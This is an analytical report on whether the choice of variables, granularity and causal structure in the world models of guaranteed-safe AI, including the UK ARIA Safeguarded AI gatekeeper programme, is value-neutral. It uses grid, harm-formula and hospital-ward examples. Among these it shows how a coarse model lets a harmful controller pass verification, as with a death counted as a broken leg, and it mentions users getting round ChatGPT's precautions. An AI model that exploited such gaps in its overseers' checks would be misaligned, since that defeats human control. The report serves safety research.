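# Are the choices of variables, detail and causal structure in AI safety models value-neutral?

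## World models, safety specifications and the claim of neutrality

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping AI systems within limits by mathematical proof. Engineers write a formal model of what a system's actions would do to the world and a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A checking program then works out how likely the system is to break the rules. The result applies to the world only as far as the model matches it. Before anything can be proved, someone has to decide which quantities the model tracks, how finely it divides people, places and times, and which things it allows to affect others. It is unclear whether these are only engineering decisions or whether some of them also settle moral questions on which the people affected disagree.

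The name and the definition come from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and David "davidad" Dalrymple, who at the time ran a British research programme built on the same idea. They criticise current practice for relying on tests, which can find faults but prove little when they find none. They note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

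### Model, specification, verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions would affect the world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The *verifier* provides the guarantee, which may be a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, which is enough for some properties of software but not for a rule against injuring people, since injuries happen outside the program.

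An appendix gives the formal version of the definition, which starts from three sets: the actions A open to the system, the observations O it can receive, and the states S the world can be in. A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). Given a present state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It can return several distributions because the builders may not know the odds. A policy is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions, and a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the number falls in a permitted range.

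The definition takes the set of states, S, as given, and every world model it admits is a function on that same S. A world model can therefore represent uncertainty about how one state leads to another, but not about whether S divides the world in the right way. A builder can reduce this limitation by making S large enough to include several rival descriptions of the world, but someone still has to think of those descriptions.

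Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the verifier can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and there are a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent. The calculation covers false predictions, but a model makes no predictions about a quantity it omits, so the omission need not add anything to ε.

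### A controller for a power grid

Power dispatch is one of the first applications listed in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of Dalrymple's programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in Britain. An invented example shows what a model's builders have to choose. A city has two districts, North and South, each drawing 50 megawatts on a winter evening. The grid is 50 megawatts short for two hours, so an AI controller must disconnect one district.

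The *state variables* are the quantities or categories that the model tracks. Here they might be the grid's frequency, the power stations' total output, and unserved energy, which is the energy customers wanted but did not get. *Granularity* is how finely the model distinguishes situations, people, places or times. If the model records unserved energy only for the whole city, disconnecting North and disconnecting South lead to the same state, with 100 megawatt-hours unserved, but if it records unserved energy by district, they lead to different states. *Causal structure* is the pattern of which variables the model allows to affect which others. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown changes demand on the grid, so a model needs an arrow from public-health policy to demand to forecast well in an epidemic. Another modeller might want an arrow leading out of the grid, from power cuts to hospital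 admissions. Together, state variables, granularity and causal structure make up the model's *vocabulary*, which determines what anyone can state in the model.

Suppose the residents of North ask for a rule that neither district may bear more than 60 per cent of the year's unserved energy. In the district model, this rule is an inequality that a verifier can check. The citywide model cannot express the rule because it has no variables for individual districts, though it may forecast frequency and total shortfall just as accurately. District figures can be added up to get the city's total but cannot be recovered from it.

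A missing arrow is harder to notice than a missing variable. For example, a model might include a variable for hospital admissions but no arrow from power cuts to admissions. Every possible controller would then satisfy a rule that it must cause fewer than ten extra admissions a year, because in this model no controller causes any. An objector would discover a missing variable when they tried to write the rule, but with only the arrow missing, they could write the rule and get a valid certificate even if power cuts do increase admissions in reality.

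### Who decides what

Dalrymple and colleagues place the moral part of the work in the safety specification. The first criterion in their definition is that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. The paper also ranks ways of building world models, but collective deliberation isn't part of that scale. The scale runs from Level 0, where there is no explicit model, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds and no particular model is necessary. At Level 3, human domain experts fully audit a set of probabilistic causal models, which a machine may have helped to write. At Level 4, a formal proof ties the model to fundamental physics, making it what the paper calls a "sound abstraction".

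The programme thesis presents the same division as a workflow. Collective deliberation feeds a dialogue about risks and benefits, which yields amendments to the specification. Expert users, scientific papers and scientific data feed their own channels, which yield amendments to the mathematical model. All amendments go into one version-control system, where people audit every change. Later documents keep a similar division. In ARIA's call for research proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), domain experts develop world models and specifications, while "diverse groups of stakeholders" deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) then explained a change of course. In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), written after that change, Ammann presents specifications as reflecting choices about risk and about trade-offs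 between preferences, and asks how to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect.

None of these papers claims that a model's vocabulary is neutral, but dividing the work between the public and experts implies it. If the public deliberates about the specification and experts are responsible for the model, then experts choose the variables, granularity and causal structure. The natural justification for leaving these choices to experts is that the choices are technical.

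Several passages in the same documents suggest that world models can also carry values. In a footnote about modelling crime or social outcomes, Dalrymple warns that "the overall structure of the model can encode bias in hard-to-notice ways", and he prefers early applications where bias is absent or where the team has a plan for it. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to state all their assumptions, so that regulators and society at large can challenge any they find socially unacceptable. Ammann wants tools that help stakeholders articulate assumptions as well as goals. ARIA's public programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ties societal values to "specifications and verification" without naming world models, yet one of the six teams it lists, led by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, works on better formal models of society.

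The sharpest exception is a definition of harm that the 2024 paper offers as a starting point. It extends a causal model with two extra features: a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a "default utility" that stands for what is normal in the context. An event causes harm if it brings about an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative event would have brought about a better one. Apply this to the grid. If the builders set the default for a winter evening at full supply, disconnecting North can count as harm. If they set it at the level of service North usually gets, and North usually gets a poor one, the same disconnection may count as no harm at all. The default comes, in the paper's words, "as part of the model". An engineer could answer that it belongs to the specification in spirit, wherever the builders happen to store it, and that seems fair. It also shows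 that the line between the two components is easier to draw in a workflow diagram than in an actual definition. (The harm formula in Dalrymple's thesis, which compares the AI's actions with its doing nothing, raises a related problem.)

Both theses aim at a "meta-ontology", a general language such as differential equations, and leave the modellers of each domain to write their own models in it, with no vocabulary fixed in advance. Such a language can be neutral between vocabularies, but whoever builds the grid model or the epidemic model must still choose one. That choice remains hard, and *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of the field, remarks in a parenthesis that the approach "does require that we solve ontology".

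### The engineering view and the opposing view

An engineer can defend the division of labour by starting from the purpose of a model, which is to answer a question. Once someone has fixed the question, the modeller needs the variables that bear on the answer and should think hard before adding others. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026), which is about AI that acts in the physical world, argues that a richer model may improve safety margins or reuse, but each added detail must be estimated and validated, and a reduced model may be better when it captures the decisive quantity. On this view, values enter with the question, and so through the specification. If the residents of North want a rule about districts, they put it in the specification, and the engineers add the variable that the citywide model lacks, without making a moral decision themselves. In some of the 2024 paper's own examples,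 it is hard to see where a moral decision could arise. To prove that an AI has translated a program correctly from one programming language into another, the modeller mostly needs the constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

Opponents of the neutrality claim draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. A specification can mention only what the vocabulary contains, so whoever chooses the vocabulary decides what the public can deliberate about. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about safety measures that aim to preserve people's power and options. Computing these measures presupposes a world model "that already contains the relevant stakeholders, options, and consequences", so someone must choose the stakeholders before the measures can protect them. The paper also observes that existing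 methods of scoring world models often assume a reference model, and so fail where correctness is "genuinely indeterminate". In such cases, an expert audit can establish that a model is well made, but not that it is the model to use.

Even the tools for public deliberation involve a choice of variables. ARIA asks researchers how best to elicit "societal risk curves", which the nuclear and aviation industries use to plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A public that draws such a curve decides how many deaths it will tolerate and how often. The curve doesn't show who dies, so two policies can have the same curve even if the deaths fall on quite different people.

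Each view has a weakness. The engineer's view assumes that the complaint arrives while someone is still willing to revise the model. The revision takes an afternoon if every district has a meter, but it may take years if nobody has collected the data, and the controller runs in the meantime. The opponents have shown that a vocabulary limits what people can state, but this is true of any description. A grid model that omits the colour of the substation doors rules out every specification about that colour, and no one loses anything. The opponents still have to show, case by case, that an omission harmed someone.

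Both sides of the neutrality debate can cite a remark in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model must describe the world at "a level of granularity that is sufficient for expressing the safety specifications" that interest them. An engineer will read this to mean that the specification determines the model's vocabulary. Whether a given model can express a given rule is a yes-or-no question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics. A footnote adds that a more abstract set of states can make some specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, but can also make predictions less accurate.

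An opponent will ask whose specifications they are. A vocabulary that suffices for the rules one group has in mind can be too poor for the rules of another. Sufficiency also sets only a minimum. The citywide model and the district model both suffice for a cap on total unserved energy, and they differ over every further rule that somebody might later want. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), which concerns the compressed states that AI systems learn for themselves, supplies a technical parallel. There the right compression depends on what it has to suffice for, and one that predicts the future accurately can still fail to sort states by their value or by the consequences of actions. ("Value" in that literature usually means expected reward and has no moral sense.)

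It matters a great deal whether the specification or the world model comes first. The 2024 paper expresses the specification in terms of the world model, but also requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, so each depends on the other. If people settle the specification first, the engineer is largely right, and the model's vocabulary follows from it. But people will tend to propose rules that the model can already express if the model exists first. Real teams presumably revise both more than once, and the important thing is then whether somebody outside the team can make them do so again.

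### A test for neutrality

None of these works defines what would make a vocabulary neutral. The definition and three questions below are this report's own and are meant for comparing very different cases by the same standard.

A choice is *value-neutral* if people who share the facts but differ in values could all accept it, because it leaves each of them able to state and enforce their view. Requiring shared facts excludes disputes in which someone is mistaken about how grids work. The missing variable prevents people from stating a rule, while the missing arrow lets them write one that binds nobody. A choice can fail this test whatever the motive behind it, even if an engineer chose the citywide model only to save computing time and never thought about North or South. Only values that people hold, or might seriously hold, count, because otherwise every model would fail for omitting details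 like the substation doors.

Three questions turn the definition into something one can put to a real decision:

1. Did rival vocabularies fit the evidence about equally well?
2. Did the choice change a verdict on which people differ morally?
3. Could the safety specification have undone the choice later?

A choice fails the test when the answers to its three questions are yes, yes and no, in that order. The citywide model fails by construction. It forecasts as well as the district model on everything they both predict, it determines whether a lopsided pattern of cuts counts as a violation, and no specification written in its vocabulary can refer to the districts.

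If any one of these answers changes, the engineering view holds again. A model with one-minute time steps will miss a frequency collapse that takes seconds, so engineers will reject it on the evidence, whatever their politics. Counting in kilowatts instead of megawatts does not change any verdict. And a district model that adds up unserved energy, treating each megawatt-hour alike, still lets the public write a specification that counts a cut in one district double.

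In the test's questions, "about equally well" has to mean equally well on the predictions that the rivals share, because a finer model also makes predictions that a coarser one does not. Philosophers dispute whether a stated goal can single out one vocabulary even then. "Undone" means undone by a different specification in the same vocabulary. Asking the modellers for a new variable does not count, because the authority to reopen the model is exactly what the two sides disagree about. This strict reading tilts the test somewhat against the engineers, so in each case it also matters how easily the modellers could have reopened the model and whether anyone outside the team was in a position to ask them to.

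## The harm formula in the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme set out to build gatekeepers, which are AI systems that let another AI system act only on proof that it meets a safety specification. In the founding thesis, Dalrymple writes out one sample specification in full:

E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

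The formula requires a chance of less than one in ten thousand that some person v in a set V comes to harm when the AI acts but would not have if it had done nothing. To calculate this chance, a program draws one possible setting ω of everything uncertain. It runs the world model on ω twice, first with the AI controller in the slot marked S and then with an idle controller, and checks whether anyone in V comes to harm only in the first run. Each draw counts as 1 if someone does and 0 if no one does, so the average over all draws, written E, is the probability of such harm.

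| Part of the formula | What it stands for | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| ω ∼ Ω | Circumstances the controller does not choose, and their odds | World model |
| V | The people whose harm can count | World model; a specification can narrow it |
| Harmed | A condition that is true or false of a person | Either one |
| WorldModel | What follows from a controller and a set of circumstances | World model |
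| DoNothing | The baseline for comparison | Named in the specification, described in the model |
| ∃, ∧, ¬ | The form of the comparison | Specification |
| 10⁻⁴ | The probability that society will tolerate | Specification |

Dalrymple draws part of this division. He writes that modellers can define a predicate like Harmed in the language they use for the model itself, whereas comparisons with what would otherwise have happened, and limits on probabilities, probably need an extended language for specifications. Experts may therefore end up defining the word with the most moral content in the formula when they write the model. In a revision of August 2024, Dalrymple changed the example from Harmed to Injured. A doctor can check for an injury, and people will agree more readily on what counts as one. But someone who loses their savings or heating is not injured, so a specification built on Injured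 does not protect them.

Even the threshold depends a little on the model, because it limits the probability of harm over the period that one run covers. If a run covers a day, a controller exactly at the limit has about a 3.6 per cent chance of harming someone over a year, assuming that the days are independent. If a run covers a year, the chance is 0.01 per cent.

### People, paths, baselines and unknowns

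Dalrymple leaves V open, which is reasonable in a sample meant for many applications. In a grid model, V might be the registered customers. No specification could then cover a lodger, a commuter or a man asleep in the station, because a specification can narrow V, for example to children if the model records ages, but cannot add anyone to it. Whether animals or people not yet born should count is a moral question that divides people who agree on all the facts, and the answer doesn't affect how well the model forecasts electricity demand. A narrow V therefore fails the three-question test. A wide V passes because each side can narrow it, though a model that follows every resident is expensive to build and slow to run.

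The world model also determines which routes from an action to harm the formula counts. Dalrymple wants the programme's models to cover "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm". If the model has no arrow from power cuts to hospital admissions, a patient's outcome is the same in both runs, which lowers the calculated probability of harm. Leaving out a protective path can raise that probability, for example if the real controller restores a hospital's supply sooner than the model allows for.

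Dalrymple doesn't argue for using inaction as the baseline, but there is a simple reason to do so. Falls, fires and infections hurt people in a large city every winter whatever a controller does, so without a baseline every controller there would fail. Subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway leaves the harm that the AI causes.

The formula's result depends on what is assumed to happen when the AI does nothing. In the invented city that is 50 megawatts short for two hours, the AI might disconnect North for the whole time. A woman there depends on a breathing machine with a 90-minute battery. If nobody steps in when the AI is idle, the entire grid fails and she comes to harm whether or not the AI acts, so the formula does not count her case. If human operators instead follow their usual rota, cutting power to North for an hour and then to South for an hour, she is safe when the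 AI is idle, and her case does count. Since the specification names the baseline, the public could replace DoNothing with the operators' rota, but only if the model contains operators.

The set of unknowns, Ω, covers things like weather, equipment faults and each person's constitution. Because both runs use the same ω, Ω also determines who would have fared differently in the other run. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a disease that kills half of all untreated patients and a treatment that cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20. The chance that the treatment kills someone who would have recovered without it is zero if everyone it kills would have died of the disease anyway, 20 per cent if they would all have recovered, and 10 per cent if the two outcomes are independent. These cases would look the same in an ordinary trial, because no patient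 can both take the treatment and go without it. A modeller who writes down a single version of Ω is therefore, in effect, choosing the probability that the treatment kills someone who would have recovered.

This dispute is more about unobservable facts than about values, and engineers have a good answer to it. The programme's modelling language is supposed to represent unknown odds as well as known ones, so a model can include the whole range from zero to 20 per cent. The specification can then require the system to pass in the worst case. Dalrymple's August revision adds adversarial calculations of this kind to the specification language. This makes the test stricter, since the treatment would have to pass at 20 per cent.

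### A death that does not count

Suppose a man would break a leg if the AI did nothing, but dies when it acts. If Harmed is a yes-or-no condition, it is true of him in both cases. The formula counts only people who are harmed when the AI acts and would not be harmed if it did nothing, so his death is not counted. A controller that turned every broken leg in the city into a death, and did no other damage, would pass with a calculated probability of zero.

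The repair depends on what lies behind the word Harmed. The model may already track injuries in detail, with Harmed as a summary of them. In that case the author of the specification can write the same formula again with Dead in place of Harmed and require the system to meet both limits. But if the model has only a single yes-or-no variable for each person, no specification can tell the death from the broken leg. Someone must first give the model finer categories, such as unhurt, slightly injured, seriously injured and dead. The condition in the formula then becomes

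Severity(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) > Severity(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω))

and the man's death counts.

Nobody who had seen this example would defend the coarse version, so its flaw looks like a mistake rather than a disagreement about values. The disagreement arises when the flaw is repaired with a scale of severity, because people who agree on all the medical facts may rank injuries differently. For example, a woman might lose a hand when the AI acts but would have gone blind if it had done nothing. The AI has helped her if the scale ranks blindness as worse, harmed her if it ranks the loss of a hand as worse, and done neither if both count as "seriously injured". A specification written in terms of Severity cannot change that ranking. Separate variables for sight, limbs and life avoid this problem, because the model then represents what happened to her and the specification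 determines which outcome is worse. The finer vocabulary is the neutral one here, provided that it distinguishes different injuries and does not merely add levels to the severity scale.

The formula also has a flaw unrelated to its vocabulary. It limits the probability that anyone is harmed, regardless of how many people are harmed. A controller that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring one person fails, while one that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a million people passes, although the expected number of victims is 0.0002 for the first and 50 for the second.

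Correcting this flaw requires no new variables, because the model already contains the people and their injuries. The specification can limit the expected number of victims, or set a separate limit for each size of accident, as a societal risk curve does. A citizens' panel that objected to the formula on this ground could get a better one without asking the modellers to change the model. The engineering view is right about this flaw, but the broken leg example shows that a small change to the case makes that view wrong.

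### Formal definitions of harm

A single yes-or-no predicate is a crude account of harm, and better ones exist. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition with a default utility as a starting point, in the form given in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Beckers and colleagues wanted a formal definition because machines, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to fall back on. Philosophers had not supplied such a definition. The paper quotes the philosopher Bradley, who calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it.

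In symbols, with u(o) for the utility of an outcome o and d for the default utility, an event x harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: the actual outcome o is worse than the default, so u(o) < d.
- H2: for some alternative x′, the fact that x happened rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

Strict harm requires a third condition:

- H3: the outcome that x′ would really have led to is at least as good as o.

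One of H2 and H3 can hold without the other because "caused" has a technical meaning. To test for causation, one may hold other variables at their actual values and then ask what x′ would have led to.

Beckers and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway. Bob, who is in the self-driving car, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob, but less badly than hitting the stationary car would have. They assign a utility of 1 to Bob being uninjured, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the stationary car, and they take 1 as the default utility.

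Three models of the same events can give three different verdicts on harm, depending on which variables they include and what values those variables can take. If the model contains only the car's action, the obstacle and Bob's outcome, the sole alternative to hitting the fence is the collision, which is worse, so the car has not harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues add a separate variable for whether the car hits the obstacle. In fact it did not, and if we hold that fixed and remove the swerve, Bob is uninjured. The car has now harmed him, though not strictly, because the real alternative was worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he could have driven round the obstacle. If the modeller represents this by giving the action variable a third value, "alert Bob", and Bob is right about his driving, the car has strictly harmed him.

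Bob and the manufacturer disagree partly about a factual matter, which is how well Bob drives. They also disagree about whether an option that the manufacturer ruled out in advance should count as an alternative, and measuring Bob's reflexes cannot settle that. Beckers and colleagues aim to state exactly what the two sides disagree about, without trying to resolve the conflict.

The technical sense of "caused" also covers a case that Dalrymple's formula misses. A military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp moments before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die in both runs, so the formula registers no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold that the drone did harm them. A formal model needs separate variables for death by the bomb and death by the rebels to give that result.

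The modeller has to choose the utilities and the default as well as the variables. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where the default is a tip, but not in much of Europe. The two cases have the same causal structure and differ only in the default. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a merit, and point out that a debate about modelling choices "cannot even be had" until someone makes the causal structure explicit. This helps in a court case after a crash, because Bob's lawyer can propose the third value. A gatekeeper, however, checks actions in advance against an existing model, and nobody speaks for Bob unless someone invited him, or a person like him, when the modellers chose the variables.

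*Quantifying Harm*, by the same authors, turns the definition into an amount. Relative to one alternative, the harm is max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), and the harm an event causes is the largest of these amounts over all the alternatives. In the case of the man with the broken leg, the broken leg could have a utility of 0.7 (an invented figure), death 0, and the default 1. If the idle controller is the only alternative, his death counts as a harm of 0.7. Someone who breaks a leg and would otherwise have been unhurt suffers a harm of 0.3. This definition fixes both flaws in the sample formula, because it accounts for severity and allows harms to different people to be added up, but someone has to assign a utility to every outcome.

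Adding up harm across people raises a further problem. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. If all 1,000 belong to one poor minority, most people will judge that policy differently from one whose victims are random. Beckers and colleagues therefore propose a penalty whenever the average harm within some group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. A public vote could set the size of the penalty and the margin. But the list of protected groups is part of the model, and someone must draw it up in advance. They give an integrated middle-class neighbourhood in the path of a new motorway as an example of a group that such a list could easily miss.

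A rival definition stays closer to Dalrymple's formula. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, whereas Beckers and colleagues compare an outcome with a default utility. The two definitions give different amounts of harm for a pair of treatments. The harsher one cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent. The gentler one cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive the disease. Both treatments save 80 per cent of patients, and doctors prefer the gentler one. With no treatment as the default action, the gentler treatment harms nobody and the harsher one harms 10 per cent. Beckers and colleagues, who compare all the available options and take being cured as the default, get 16 per cent for the gentler treatment and 20 per cent for the harsher one. Both definitions rank the treatments the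 same way, but a specification that capped harm at 12 per cent would allow both treatments under Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition and neither under that of Beckers and colleagues.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor can refuse to treat anyone and "we end up harming nobody". Dalrymple's formula has the same property, because an idle controller produces two identical runs and so always passes. This seems less of a problem for a gatekeeper than for a doctor, because the thesis also provides for specifications of task success, which an idle controller would presumably fail.

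Richens and colleagues object to the default utility with a case in which Alice robs Bob of an amount K, but the total effect of her action on his utility is zero and he ends up with a utility of 1. If the default is 1, she has done him no harm. The obvious answer is that she harmed him by K, but that requires a default of 1 + K, and they argue that a standard for harm should not depend on the size of the theft. They prefer to measure harm along a chosen causal path. Beckers and colleagues reply that the choice of path gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom" to tailor the result. On either definition, someone has to make a choice about causal structure that can change the verdict.

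### A general language, auditors and public deliberation

The programme's documents contain three possible replies to all this. One is that the programme builds only a meta-ontology, or general modelling language, and imposes no ontology. An ontology here is a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world and their relations. Dalrymple follows the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the world's complexity is endless and that designers should build in only the methods for capturing it. The mathematical restrictions are therefore very light. States may be discrete or continuous, and even infinite-dimensional, and the dynamics may be random or deterministic. In the second thesis, Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of most modern databases.

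The comparison also shows the limit of the reply, because a hospital using a relational database must still decide whether to have a column for pain, and modellers using the programme's language must still choose between a yes-or-no Harmed and separate variables for sight, limbs and life. The language can make these choices easier to revise. Models written in it fit together, so a hospital's analysts could write their own model and connect it to the grid's, and version control would record who changed what. But the language doesn't determine who can make modellers revise their choices. By August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. Judging by their titles, the closest to the question of how much detail a model should have is Fernando Rosas's project at the University of Sussex on world models with abstractions at several scales.

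Another reply is that people audit every model. Dalrymple regards this as essential, because the proofs assume that the model is right about what might happen. The tools he wants include ways to inspect sample runs and to compare incoming data with the model while the system operates. In the broken-leg example, if the model tracks only whether a person is harmed, the auditor sees "harmed" in the runs both with and without the AI, and nothing looks wrong. Live data will not reveal the problem either if the sensors report the same yes-or-no variable. An auditor who thinks about real injuries will notice the problem at once, but that idea has to come from outside the model. Auditing can therefore test the choice of variables only if the auditors include people who know or care about what the model leaves out, and in the thesis Dalrymple mainly has scientific experts in mind.

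The last reply is public deliberation. In the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple warns that a recipe for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications is risky if those specifications do not reflect everyone they affect. The planned remedy was a "sociotechnical gate" within the machine-learning part of the programme. In the August revision, Dalrymple moved this work into the part that builds the tools, arguing that applications could not succeed without it. ARIA called for proposals in October 2024, offering £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months and planning a further £1 million for later studies of social impact. The £3.4 million is just under 6 per cent of the programme's £59 million.

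The call covers public deliberation about specifications and risk thresholds, bargaining between groups whose goals conflict, and the governance of organisations that develop the technology. It does not cover how the public might choose a model's variables. However, the teams may advise the builders of the modelling tools on what those tools should let people do, and they may write software for use in world models as well as in specifications. A team could use this freedom to let a citizens' panel request a new variable. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe's project on formal models of society, which ARIA funds, comes closer to addressing the choice of vocabulary than the call's wording suggests.

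A panel with the remit described in the call could certainly change the formula to account for the number of victims, and it could lower the threshold or change the baseline. Whether it could fix the broken-leg case depends on what the model already contains. The panel might well find the problem, since ordinary people are good at asking "what if he dies?", but it would then need the experts' help to fix it.

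### The change of course

In the original plan, Dalrymple hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus, and then an agreement between the main powers, to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Under such an agreement, whoever wrote the gatekeeper's models would have chosen the vocabulary in which much of the world could object to what AI did.

ARIA has since scaled back that plan. It cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme after offering up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. It moved the £18 million meant for that part to the modelling and verification tools. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the change: AI has advanced faster than expected in the first thesis, and timely international consensus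 on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme, which runs to the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and models in large quantities, starting with cybersecurity.

Ammann's example of a specification is still a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. She is more explicit than Dalrymple about where the remaining risk lies. As machines take over the proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to examine these with care. The vocabulary of a world model is surely among the surrounding assumptions. She wants tools for articulating assumptions and ways for people to contest systems already in use. But when she describes success for the work on deliberation, she returns to the old division between specifications and models. She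 wants the specifications to come close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection, but sets no such standard for the models.

The turn to cybersecurity makes the omission less pressing for now, because in verified software the program supplies much of the vocabulary. But Ammann's list of later applications includes hospital triage, epidemiology and clinical trials. For scientific models whose causal structure is uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to check for consistency rather than correctness. A model could pass such a check even if it treated death and a broken leg as the same state.

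## Merging states: what accuracy decides and what it leaves open

Treating death and a broken leg as one state is plainly a mistake, but every model has to merge some situations, because a model that kept them all separate would be too large to use. An engineer may hope to choose which ones by accuracy alone, merging two situations if the predictions stay correct and keeping them separate otherwise. Computer scientists have worked out exactly when merging doesn't reduce accuracy, and their conditions are precise enough to try on a small example.

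### A hospital ward

On a hypothetical hospital ward, an AI controller decides at the start of each shift which patients get a nurse. Each patient is either stable or unstable, and either in pain or not. Ten patients therefore make 20 yes-or-no variables and, leaving deaths aside, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. Fifteen patients make 30 variables and about 1.07 billion states. For the ten-patient ward, a table of the odds of moving from each state to every other would have about 1.1 trillion entries for a single action. If the modellers leave out pain, that ward has 1,024 states and the table has about a million entries.

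A *state abstraction* is a rule that treats several detailed situations as one situation in a simpler model. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared such rules for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of decisions taken in steps. A process of this kind has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward, which is the number that the controller tries to make as large as possible over time. Under the strictest rule, modellers may merge two states s₁ and s₂ only if two equations hold for every action a and every group G of merged states:

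- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)
- Σ_{s′∈G} P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′∈G} P(s′ | s₂, a)

R is the reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. So the two states must have the same reward and the same total probability of leading into each group, but they need not lead to the same detailed states. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) lists the rule under two names, bisimulation and model-irrelevance.

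In the ward example, the reward is 1 for each patient alive at the end of the shift. Pain has no effect on survival or stability. The table gives the odds for an unstable patient who gets a nurse.

| At the end of the shift | Began in pain | Began without pain |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, in pain | 12% | 6% |
| Stable, not in pain | 48% | 54% |
| **Stable, total** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Unstable, in pain | 6% | 3% |
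| Unstable, not in pain | 24% | 27% |
| **Unstable, total** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Dead** | **10%** | **10%** |

The detailed rows differ, but the totals agree, and the expected reward is 0.9 in both columns. If the same holds for stable patients and for patients without a nurse, the modellers can drop pain and lose nothing. Walsh, Li and Littman report a theorem in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that, under this rule, the best plan in the simplified model is also the best plan in the detailed one.

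"Best" here means best by the reward. Suppose every unstable patient has a nurse, one nurse is free, and two stable patients remain, one in pain and one comfortable. These two patients are identical in the simplified model, so the controller's choice between them is arbitrary, even though sending the nurse to the patient in pain would cause no additional deaths. Because the model omits pain, a specification written in terms of this model also can't forbid leaving a patient in pain while a nurse is free.

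The modellers can no longer leave pain out of the model if they subtract 0.2 from the reward for each patient who is in pain at the end of the shift, even though every probability stays the same. An unstable patient with a nurse then brings an expected reward of 0.864 if she began in pain and 0.882 if she did not, so the first equation fails. The condition for merging states without loss includes the reward, which specifies what is worth achieving, so a change in values alone can change whether the states can be merged.

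### Whose reward?

An engineer can reply, as with the power grid, that somebody made the moral decision before the modelling, by choosing to reward only survival. If the public had deliberated and concluded that pain should not influence where nurses go, leaving pain out of the model would serve the public.

This defence works when the reward covers everything that anyone will later want to require. In the guaranteed safe AI framework it usually won't, because the specification is separate from the reward. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that specifications include bounded rewards as a special case but can also contain conditions that reward functions typically cannot express, such as comparisons with what would otherwise have happened. A hospital might merge states in its model without losing anything relevant to the controller's reward, then give the same model to a gatekeeper without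 checking whether the merger removed distinctions the gatekeeper needs.

The danger grows with the coarser rules that Li and colleagues compare. One preserves only the value of each action under the best policy, another only the best action and its value, and the coarsest only the best action. Walsh and colleagues illustrate these rules with a small grid world in which a state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that rises with the colour's number, and is never the best choice. A rule that preserves every action's value keeps the colour, but one that preserves only the best action and its value drops it. The resulting model is much smaller, and the best plan remains correct.

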